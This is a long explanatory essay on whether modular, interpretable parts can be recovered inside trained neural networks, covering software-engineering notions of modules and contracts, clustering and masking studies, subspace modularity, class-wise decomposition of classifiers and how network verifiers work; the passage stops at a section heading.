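# Whether modular, interpretable components can be recovered inside end-to-end trained neural networks

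## What a module is and why it would help to find one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures how wrong the network's answers are and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training is end-to-end when one overall error drives all of these adjustments and no part of the network has its own specification. Nearly all of today's language models and image classifiers are trained this way.

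People write ordinary software in modules, which are parts that each do one job, interact with the rest through a narrow interface, and make sense on their own. An engineer can therefore test one module without running the others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies trained networks through their internal computations, have spent much of their effort looking for similar parts that nobody designed. As Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. If a network did contain modules, people could inspect and repair it piece by piece, and perhaps prove things about the whole from facts about the pieces.

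### Modules in engineering

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces if the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and then joins those, ten at a time. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

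Simon called systems with this kind of structure "nearly decomposable" and gave a building as his example. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles within a room insulate badly. A few hours after a cold start, the cubicles in any one room have reached the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. The rooms still differ from one another, and the whole building evens out only after days. In the short run, then, each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others. Simon remarked that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he found it common in nature because systems that grow out of stable subassemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

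Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program makes an index by taking each line of a text, rotating its words in every possible way and listing the results alphabetically. The first design has one module per processing step, and all the modules share a format for storing text in memory. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on the storage format, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. If a programmer later changes how the program packs characters into memory, every module in the first design has to change, but in the second only the line-storage module does.

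Parnas added that the two designs could turn out identical as running code, because the boundaries between modules exist in the representation people use to understand and change the program, and the machine does not need them. This matters for neural networks because a trained network comes only in its running form. Someone who looks for modules in it may find no trace of any, or may find that several ways of dividing it fit equally well.

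An interface also needs terms, which Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, modelled on commercial contracts such as a courier's. The client supplies a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the client's side is a precondition on the inputs and the supplier's side is a postcondition on the outputs. A contract is therefore a guarantee about a part's outputs that holds if its inputs meet stated assumptions. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the calling code; if the postcondition fails, it is in the module. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the listed conditions has no other obligations, so an engineer can rely on a module without looking inside.

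Contracts make it possible to prove a whole system correct from its parts, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that whenever component M belongs to a system that satisfies assumption A, that system also satisfies property P. The simplest rule then has two premises and a conclusion:

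1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component guarantees P, given A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component guarantees A, given nothing at all.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P.

Suppose a sensor unit always outputs a speed between 0 and 200, whatever happens to the sensor, and a brake controller never exceeds its force limit as long as the speed it receives is between 0 and 200. The sensor unit satisfies the controller's assumption, so we can conclude that the combined system never exceeds the limit without examining the two together. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, uses the same form of reasoning for components that run continuously, where a component may assume that a condition holds at every time step and must guarantee its own property at every time step.

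This can greatly reduce the work, because a combined system can have as many states as the product of its components' state counts. Two components with 1,000 states each can have up to a million joint states. But the reduction depends on the assumption A being much simpler than M₂. Using M₂ itself as A always satisfies the rule but doesn't reduce the work. Similarly, a description of part of a neural network is of little use if it is as complicated as the part itself.

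### Why end-to-end training does not require modules

Training measures error only at the network's output, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs count as equally good, regardless of how the network is organized inside. If an early stage overshoots by 5 and a later stage subtracts 5, the error is zero and training has nothing to correct. The early stage then makes sense only together with the later one, and an engineer who fixed only the early stage would make the network worse.

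Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe this effect at a larger scale, between whole models that feed one another at Google. A model trained on a miscalibrated signal adapts to the miscalibration, so silently correcting the signal upstream disrupts the model. They call the general pattern "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also point out that engineers use machine learning exactly when they cannot write the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic, so usually no one could have specified what each part should do.

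Simon's argument from evolution doesn't carry over easily to neural networks either. In his parable, the watchmaker Hora builds watches from subassemblies that have to hold together on their own. A network is complete from the first step of training, so no part of it ever has to be stable by itself.

None of this rules modules out, and training details matter. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related arithmetic rules at once, with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. They then extracted the weights that mattered most for each rule. Without the penalty, these subnetworks were large and diffuse and only partly preserved their own rule. With a strong enough penalty, they became compact and stayed close to the full network's accuracy on that rule. This is encouraging, but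 researchers rarely design the training of large models around such a penalty.

### The parts of a transformer

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same input in parallel, and a stack of layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

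Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each transformer layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, and both add their output to the stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

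Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head's contribution is independent of the others and adds to theirs. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens to take information from, and a separate set determines what to copy. The MLP block works on each token's vector separately. It typically expands the vector to about four times its width, applies the nonlinear function, and projects the result back.

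This design is modular in the source code, but the interface between its blocks is a problem. Every block takes as input the sum of everything earlier blocks have written, in a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating this whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change what the model does, so a single coordinate of the stream has no fixed meaning. The stream is also crowded, with about 100 times as many neurons upstream as it has dimensions halfway through a 50-layer model. It resembles the shared storage format in Parnas's first design, which every module depends on.

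Researchers therefore usually look for features, meaning directions in the activity (or learned units) that each stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have neurons or dimensions by letting features overlap. This overlap causes interference, so a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. The first feature can be stored as positive values and the second as negative values. A ReLU then recovers either one, and errs only when both are present. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLU readout leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, whereas a purely linear readout always leaves at least half unexplained.

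*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks but called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Superposition in large language models remains a disputed hypothesis. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which fits the hypothesis, but this also happens when feature directions have no overlap and are simply not aligned with individual neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a boundary around a group of neurons will tend to split features.

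To find out what a part does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they replace its activity with zero, its average, or some other value and observe what the network can no longer do as well. The choice of value matters because later layers may never receive a zero from that part in normal operation, in which case the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. In patching, they copy activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying one head's activity from the second run into the first changes the answer to Rome, that activity carried information about the landmark or its city. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, based on evidence like this.

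### Five tests for a module

Researchers have no agreed definition of a module inside a network, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls defining and measuring modularity an open problem. *Are Neural Nets Modular* (2020) looks for specialisation and reuse. A network that multiplies in two different contexts, for example, would use the same multiplier for both. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that a part can have its own wiring without a meaningful role, so separate wiring is too weak a criterion. The engineering ideas above suggest five tests, roughly in order of increasing difficulty.

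1. The part is sufficient for the behaviour. When researchers keep it and ablate everything else, the behaviour survives.
2. The part is necessary. When they ablate it and keep everything else, the behaviour fails. A part can pass the first test and fail here if the network has a second route to the same answer. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other components make up for a damaged one, among the things that complicate such experiments.
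3. The part is specific to the behaviour. Ablating it harms its own task much more than other tasks. Without this requirement the first layer of a network would count as a module for everything, since every task fails without it.
4. The description of the part is correct on all inputs. This is the step from an experimental finding to a contract.
5. The part still works when combined with other parts, including in arrangements that training never produced.

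Experiments on the small arithmetic networks bear on some of these tests. When Shi, Ouyang and Qian silenced all weights except those selected for one rule, accuracy on that rule largely survived, which is evidence of sufficiency. Accuracy on the other rules dropped. This is close to evidence of specificity, but it shows what the kept part cannot do, while specificity, the third test, concerns what the network cannot do without that part. Shi, Ouyang and Qian also reconnected extracted parts along different pathways and, without retraining, reconstructed a composite computation that the network had learned, which is a limited version of the fifth test.

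The fourth test differs from the others because it requires a claim about every input. Ablation and patching give results on a sample of inputs, usually as an average, and a single bad input is enough to break a contract. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, which is far too many to test, so a claim about all of them has to come from mathematical reasoning about the weights.

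### Why approximate descriptions may not add up

When parts have exact contracts, each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption, so errors don't accumulate, however long the chain is. Descriptions of network parts are nearly always approximate, though, and small errors can grow along the chain.

Take a network with n stages and a simple description of each. On any given input, a description differs from its stage by at most d. Each stage magnifies differences by at most a factor L, so that two inputs a distance x apart lead to outputs at most Lx apart. Let E(k) be the gap, after k stages, between the vector that the network actually computes and the one that the chained descriptions predict. The next stage can stretch the existing gap to at most L·E(k), and its description adds up to d of new error:

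E(k+1) ≤ L·E(k) + d.

There is no gap at the start, so it is at most d after one stage, d + Ld after two, and d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) after n. Summing the series gives

E(n) ≤ d(L^n − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply nd when L is exactly 1. With d = 0.01 and ten stages, the bound is 0.10 for L = 1 and 10.23 for L = 2, about a thousand times the error of any single description. With twenty stages and L = 2 it exceeds 10,000. To bring the ten-stage figure for L = 2 back down to 0.10, each description would have to be about a hundred times more accurate.

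This is a worst case. Actual errors may partly cancel, and a stage that doubles differences in one direction may shrink them in most others, but a guarantee still has to cover the worst case. The residual stream makes the bound harder to keep small. Each block adds its output to its input, so if the block alone magnifies differences by up to K, the simplest safe value of L for the whole step is 1 + K, which is always above 1. Researchers who assembled a proof about a small transformer from descriptions of its parts ran into this kind of error growth.

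The derivation also needs each description to be accurate on the slightly wrong vectors that the previous description supplies. The network itself may never produce those vectors, so measuring a description's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show that it is accurate on them.

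## Groups of neurons and weights cut from the wiring

The most direct way to look for modules is to divide a trained network into groups and check whether each group performs a distinct function. Around 2020, researchers tried this on small image classifiers using only the weights. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show why later researchers stopped relying on the weights alone.

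### Clusters in the wiring

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins each pair of connected neurons in adjacent layers. The line's thickness is the absolute value of the weight between them, so the graph ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits. They then looked for groups of neurons with thick lines within each group and thin lines between groups.

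Their measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division into k groups X₁, …, X_k,

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

Here W(X, rest) is the total thickness of the lines that leave group X, and vol(X) is the total thickness of each neuron's lines, summed over the neurons in the group. If vol(X) is 10 and lines with a total thickness of 2 leave the group, the group contributes 0.2 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. If this share were zero, no signal could pass between groups, and an engineer could analyse each one alone without error. A random division into four equal groups would give about 75%.

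Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long on a large graph, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to place strongly connected neurons near one another, then groups neighbouring points. Because this procedure returns groups for any graph, even a random one, they also clustered versions of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer as a control. A trained network is clusterable relative to chance if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

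An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives the clearest numbers. It divides networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each into four groups of neurons. All the networks were pruned, meaning that a final phase of training deleted 90% of their weights. Some were also trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Each condition had ten networks, with 320 shuffles of each network.

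| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

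Dropout made networks more clusterable, although it might be expected to do the opposite by pushing each neuron to draw on many inputs rather than rely on any one. Lange and colleagues later found the same effect with different measures of modularity. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout are the exception in the table. Only one of the ten was more clusterable than its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than every one of theirs. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the difference from the CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout, since both groups classified just 42% of test photographs correctly.

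Clusterability seems to come with learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

The effect is small, though. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, 46% of the average group's connection weight crosses its boundary, against 51% after shuffling. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In the 2021 version, Filan and colleagues found that all the larger classifiers they took from other researchers were clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves. But a mid-sized network they trained on CIFAR-10 was typically clusterable in this sense only with both dropout and pruning, and pruning is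 not standard practice.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tests whether such groups matter to the network with an ablation experiment on one Fashion-MNIST network. The researchers divided the network into ten clusters, split each cluster by layer, and silenced the resulting 24 pieces one at a time. For each piece, they compared the damage with that from silencing 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer. Nine pieces mattered by their criteria, which included a loss of more than one percentage point of accuracy and more damage than any of the random sets. The most important piece held about a quarter of the first layer, and silencing it reduced accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with about 0.4 for random neurons. This is good evidence that the piece matters, but the researchers warn that their work provides "almost no understanding of the specific function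 of 'modules'".

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, went further and tested whether clusters are specialised. More clusters were highly important than chance would predict, although in several networks the typical cluster was no more important than a random group of neurons. In most of the networks, a single artificial image could also excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related things. The clusters did not correspond to classes. Silencing a cluster caused damage that was, on average, spread more evenly over the classes than the damage from silencing random neurons. Other researchers have since tried to separate classes directly. Hod and colleagues' method can't identify a cluster's sub-task, so they recommend it for choosing which groups to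 examine.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the clusters in ordinary trained models are highly enmeshed. To get cleaner clusters, they then trained models with a penalty on interaction between clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the models did not show more task specialisation. I think this is the most damaging result for the approach, because the early work hoped that cleaner clusters and task specialisation would go together.

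Neurons can also be grouped in more than one reasonable way. Lange and colleagues clustered neurons by how they respond to inputs, and again by how they affect outputs. The two methods produced largely different groups.

### Weights that one function needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber start from the function instead of the wiring. They argue that neurons are the wrong unit, because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights, and the neuron may do little more than pass signals along.

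Their method learns a mask over the weights of a finished network. They freeze every weight wᵢ and give it a score lᵢ, and the probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At each step they draw a random on-or-off mask from these probabilities, run the masked network on examples of one function only, and adjust the scores to reduce

error on that function + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N).

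The second term pushes every score down, so a weight remains only if the function depends on it. At the end, the method keeps the weights whose probability exceeds one half. The mask must either keep a weight unchanged or remove it, because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of uncovering an existing one.

Csordás and colleagues used these masks to test for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and for reuse. A programmer would expect both from modular code.

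To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. They learned one mask from additions and another from multiplications. The masks overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself explains some of the low overlap. They concluded that networks have some tendency to specialise. An ordinary feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several time steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

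To test for reuse, they gave networks four numbers and asked for a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The networks learned two adders, although one would have been enough for both sums. With only the weights in the first sum's mask, the LSTM got 100% on the first sum and 1% on the second, which is chance level. With only those weights removed, it got 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. The feedforward network separated the sums less cleanly, getting 20% on the first and 94% on the second after the same removal.

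Each adder in the LSTM is therefore sufficient, necessary and specific, at least as measured by average accuracy. No cluster did as well. But understanding or repairing one adder would not explain or repair the other, and in a large network nobody would know how many copies to look for.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to sharing. To share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, but the weights that move the data also change it. They saw a similar lack of sharing when they trained a network on digit images with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each rearrangement and reused the later layers, but it shared few weights until it ran out of free ones.

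They also studied networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. After training a network on all kinds of commands, they trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and accuracy on combined commands fell. If the network had used one general rule for combining commands, a mask trained on the subset should have preserved it.

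These were small networks, and later evidence on reuse is more encouraging. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for ten string-editing operations in a transformer. Circuits for similar operations shared many units and partly worked on each other's tasks, and the researchers could combine circuits to carry out more complex operations. So the failure to reuse an adder does not hold for all networks, though reuse is more likely among related operations like these.

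### Subspaces instead of neurons

Clusters and masks both follow the network's own neurons and weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this can hide modules. Suppose one computation uses a number a, another uses a number b, and two neurons carry a + b and a − b. Neither neuron is specialised, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates a from b. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, each more permissive than the one before:

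- Unit-level modularity: each computation has its own neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity: each computation has its own set of directions after a rotation of the whole space.
- Linear modularity: the same, but after any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it may stretch the space. This covers cases such as neurons that carry a and a + b, where no rotation can separate the two numbers.

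Their test comes from neuroscience. In a double dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. To apply this to a network, they learn a matrix Q that turns the activity h into z = Qh. They divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. Training adjusts Q so that a simple readout from each task's block can produce that task's answers. Then, at every time step of a run, they apply Q, set one block to zero, map back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue. The score is

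max(0, smaller own-task drop − larger other-task drop),

where the drops are losses in accuracy from ablating each block.

One of their experiments used recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both tasks.

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
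|---|---|---|
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The own-task drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the other-task drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so these averages give a score of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, so even a perfect split could score only about 0.37 here. Only the general linear map worked on this task, while neurons and rotations scored close to zero.

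The main result concerns recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. Two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger, have no computation in common. Earlier researchers had found specialised neurons in networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not in networks that use tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1.

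| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from ranking neurons by how much their activity varies in each task. A direct search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so the gap between neurons and rotated directions isn't just a result of the ranking. The scores also depend partly on the optimiser. In the softplus column, the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73, although every rotation is a linear map and the best linear map must therefore score at least as high as the best rotation.

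### What the ablations cover

Saha and colleagues used ablation only in their experiments on recurrent networks, although they also write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, separate "under subspace ablation". For the vision and language models, they learned Q from pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in the other. They then tested it by retrieval, counting how many of an item's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the right property. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. When they could only reassign neurons, the ratio was 1.1. In GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models, general linear maps again separated the properties much better than reassigning neurons did.

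Retrieval shows that the information can be read out separately, but not that the rest of the model uses it separately. For example, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the motion and colour networks that predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence, explaining about 77% of the variance, yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a point. They acknowledge that the vision and language subspaces still need a behavioural test.

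*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for five tasks about linguistic form with circuits for five tasks that put language to use. The two kinds of circuit overlapped little, but the pattern of overlap did not support a division into a formal and a functional network. This gives some reason for caution about dividing language processing into modules. It doesn't directly contradict the results on syntax and semantics, because those concern subspaces rather than circuits, and form versus function is a slightly different distinction.

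### Whether an optimised subspace is a module

Like a probe, a flexible enough learned map may find structure that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues ran controls for this, and the dissociations they found are clearly not produced by the optimiser alone. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, against 0.26 for the real learned maps. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation also scored close to zero, as expected.

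The sizes of the scores are less certain. During training, Saha and colleagues regularly measured how much each ablation hurt its own task and kept the version of Q that did best. They therefore selected Q partly on the quantity they report, though they took the final measurements on fresh trials. The linear scores of 0.47 and 0.70 also match the best results across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried.

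Even if the scores are accurate, a subspace like this does not qualify as a module. Removing the residual block lowered performance on both motion and colour by about 15 points, so both tasks depend on activity outside their own blocks. The blocks also share neurons, and the network applies tanh to each neuron separately. If two blocks contribute a and b to a neuron's input, the neuron outputs tanh(a + b), which generally differs from tanh(a) + tanh(b). When a = b = 1, the first is 0.96 and the second is 1.52. Each computation can therefore change the other's result when both are active. The 11-task experiment wouldn't reveal this, because each trial involves only one task.

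An engineer could still use such a subspace to switch off one function while leaving another mostly intact, which is useful when no neuron in the network is specialised. But the evidence is average accuracy on 500 trials per task, which is not enough to guarantee how the subspace will behave.

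## Class modules and layer contracts in image classifiers

Software engineers and verification researchers first specified what a part of a network should do, then tried to extract a part that does it or prove that one exists. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, where "recognise class k" is a ready-made specification.

### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split a trained ten-class classifier into ten modules. Each module takes the same image as the original network and decides whether it belongs to one class. They build the module for the digit 0, for example, in three steps:

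1. They run training images of 0 through the network and delete the connections of hidden neurons that stay inactive. What remains answers "0" to everything.
2. They run a similar number of images of other digits and restore the connections that those images need.
3. They merge the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output by averaging their weights.

All ten modules run on each image. If exactly one gives a positive output, the image is assigned that module's class. Otherwise, it is assigned the class of the module with the highest probability for its own class.

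Pan and Rajan tested this on 16 small networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each. The recombined modules equalled or beat the original network's test accuracy in nine cases, and the average loss was 0.01 percentage points. That average is misleading because one network gained 3.45 points, which offsets losses of 2.14 and 1.57 points in two others. Without that network, the average loss is 0.24 points.

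The modules also overlap substantially, with average similarity ranging from 0.40 to 0.75, where 0 means no shared weights and 1 means identical modules. Another version of step 2 usually brought the similarity below 0.1, but average accuracy fell to 23%.

Modules can be reused well within one dataset. Pan and Rajan combined pairs of modules from the same network into two-class classifiers and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same two classes. Across 180 pairs, the average difference in accuracy was 0.03 percentage points. The worst result was for T-shirts and shirts, where the combined modules had an accuracy of 52.4%, barely better than guessing, compared with 84.7% for the network trained from scratch.

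Reusing modules across datasets reduces performance more than reusing them within one. Pairing a digit module with a letter module lost 5.4 points on average, and pairing it with a module for a Japanese character lost 8.3. A module learns to reject only the other classes in its own dataset, so it has an unstated precondition that the image shows one of the original ten classes. This violates Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule. Some of the loss may instead come from an error in handling the labels. Each digit was paired with ten letters and ten Japanese characters, which gave 20 sets of ten pairs. In 16 of them, the worst partner was the one with the same class number as the digit, such as D for 3, and visual similarity doesn't explain that pattern.

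Replacing modules also had mixed results. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 500 images of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit. Swapping in a module for 5 from a better network raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%. But when they replaced modules from one-layer networks with modules for the same class from four-layer networks, accuracy rose in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 points on average.

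Convolutional networks needed a different method because they apply the same weights at every position in an image, so deleting a weight for one position deletes it for all. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) instead recorded which output positions each class leaves inactive. On nine combinations of network and dataset, with up to 200 classes, the modules lost an average of 1.77 points of accuracy. Pairs of modules from different datasets lost 12.1 points, or 7.6 after each module was adjusted using examples of the class it now had to reject.

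The lab's summary, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), describes a later extension to recurrent networks and argues that engineers can trace a fault to a module and replace that module. But modules overlap, so if the fault lies in weights that several modules share, replacing one module leaves the fault in the others.

### Agreement near the decision boundary

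Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that test accuracy is too weak a check of whether modules behave like the original network. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs can disagree on as many as 10%. Even a gain in accuracy is a warning sign, because the modules that gained 3.45 points must have given different answers from the original network on at least 3.45% of the test images.

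They expect the important differences near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. They therefore propose a contract with two parts:

- **Agreement.** Among inputs near the boundary, the recombined components and the original network disagree on at most a fraction ε.
- **Separation.** For any two components, the number of units they share, divided by the number that either uses, is at most γ. Each component must also drop at least a fraction η of the original's units.

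Without the second part, a full copy of the network for each class would pass. The experiments use ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a large network, so the experiments use the margin between the two highest class scores instead and test on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins.

Their procedure, SAVED, starts with one copy of the network per class. It then generates inputs close to the decision boundary by altering an example until its predicted class changes and repeatedly halving the distance between the original and altered versions. Next, it learns a mask for each copy, much as Csordás and colleagues did, except that each mask removes whole neurons or channels. The mask removes half of them and is trained to preserve decisions on both boundary and ordinary inputs. Finally, SAVED recombines the copies and checks the contract.

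Lee and colleagues compared SAVED with other ways of pruning BERT-small, a small language transformer, on DBPedia-14, a text dataset with 14 classes:

| Method | Disagreement near boundary | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED, all units starting equal | 0.052 | 0.363 |
| SAVED, favouring large weights at the start | 0.127 | 0.922 |
| Wanda (weight size and activity), single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 |
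| Wanda, whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 |
| Mutual information with the labels, whole neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Only the first row meets the contract. Wanda on single weights preserves decisions best, but it keeps almost the same weights for every class.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their boundaries under decomposition, while vision models often do not. Their evidence on language transformers is one success in two attempts. The same language model failed on AG News, a four-class dataset, with a disagreement of 0.213. Both vision models, a ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed the agreement test on CIFAR-10 in every configuration that met the separation test. Lee and colleagues report these results only as pass or fail, so it is hard to tell how close the models came to passing.

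Their explanation is that BERT keeps information about each class in its own sparse set of units, whereas vision models spread it over features that many classes share. This is plausible for vision, where masks that preserved decisions overlapped almost completely. For BERT, the overlap figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because SAVED's largest overlap, 0.363, is about what chance would produce. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.333. BERT may have class-specific parts, or it may be redundant enough that many different halves can preserve its decisions.

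The agreement condition is also an average, so it is not a contract in Meyer's sense. On DBPedia-14, the component for the worst class disagreed with the original on 51% of its boundary inputs. The recombined model still passed because other components compensated, but an engineer could not safely reuse that component alone. Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that decomposition makes verification faster, but leave the connection between the two to future work.

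### How a verifier checks a network

Researchers use a neural network verifier to cover every input in a region. This program takes a network, the region and an unwanted output, and tries either to prove that no input in the region produces that output or to find one that does.

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x − y), n₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), n₃ = ReLU(0.5 − y).

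The score for class A is 3n₁ + n₃ and the score for class B is n₂. Suppose we want to prove that A wins whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.8 and y is between 0 and 0.4.

A verifier first computes bounds, layer by layer. Here n₁ is between 0 and 0.8, n₂ between 0 and 0.2, and n₃ between 0.1 and 0.5. So A scores at least 0.1 and B at most 0.2, which doesn't establish whether A always scores higher than B. The bounds are loose because A's lowest score and B's highest occur at different inputs.

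The verifier then splits the problem according to whether n₂ is active:

- If n₂ is inactive, B scores 0 and A scores at least 0.1.
- If n₂ is active, x + y is more than 1. Since y is at most 0.4, x must be more than 0.6, so n₁ is more than 0.2 and A scores more than 0.7. B still scores at most 0.2.

A wins in both cases, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. But each neuron whose state remains uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce a billion. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits, but all known exact methods remain exponential in the worst case.

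### Patterns of active neurons as preconditions

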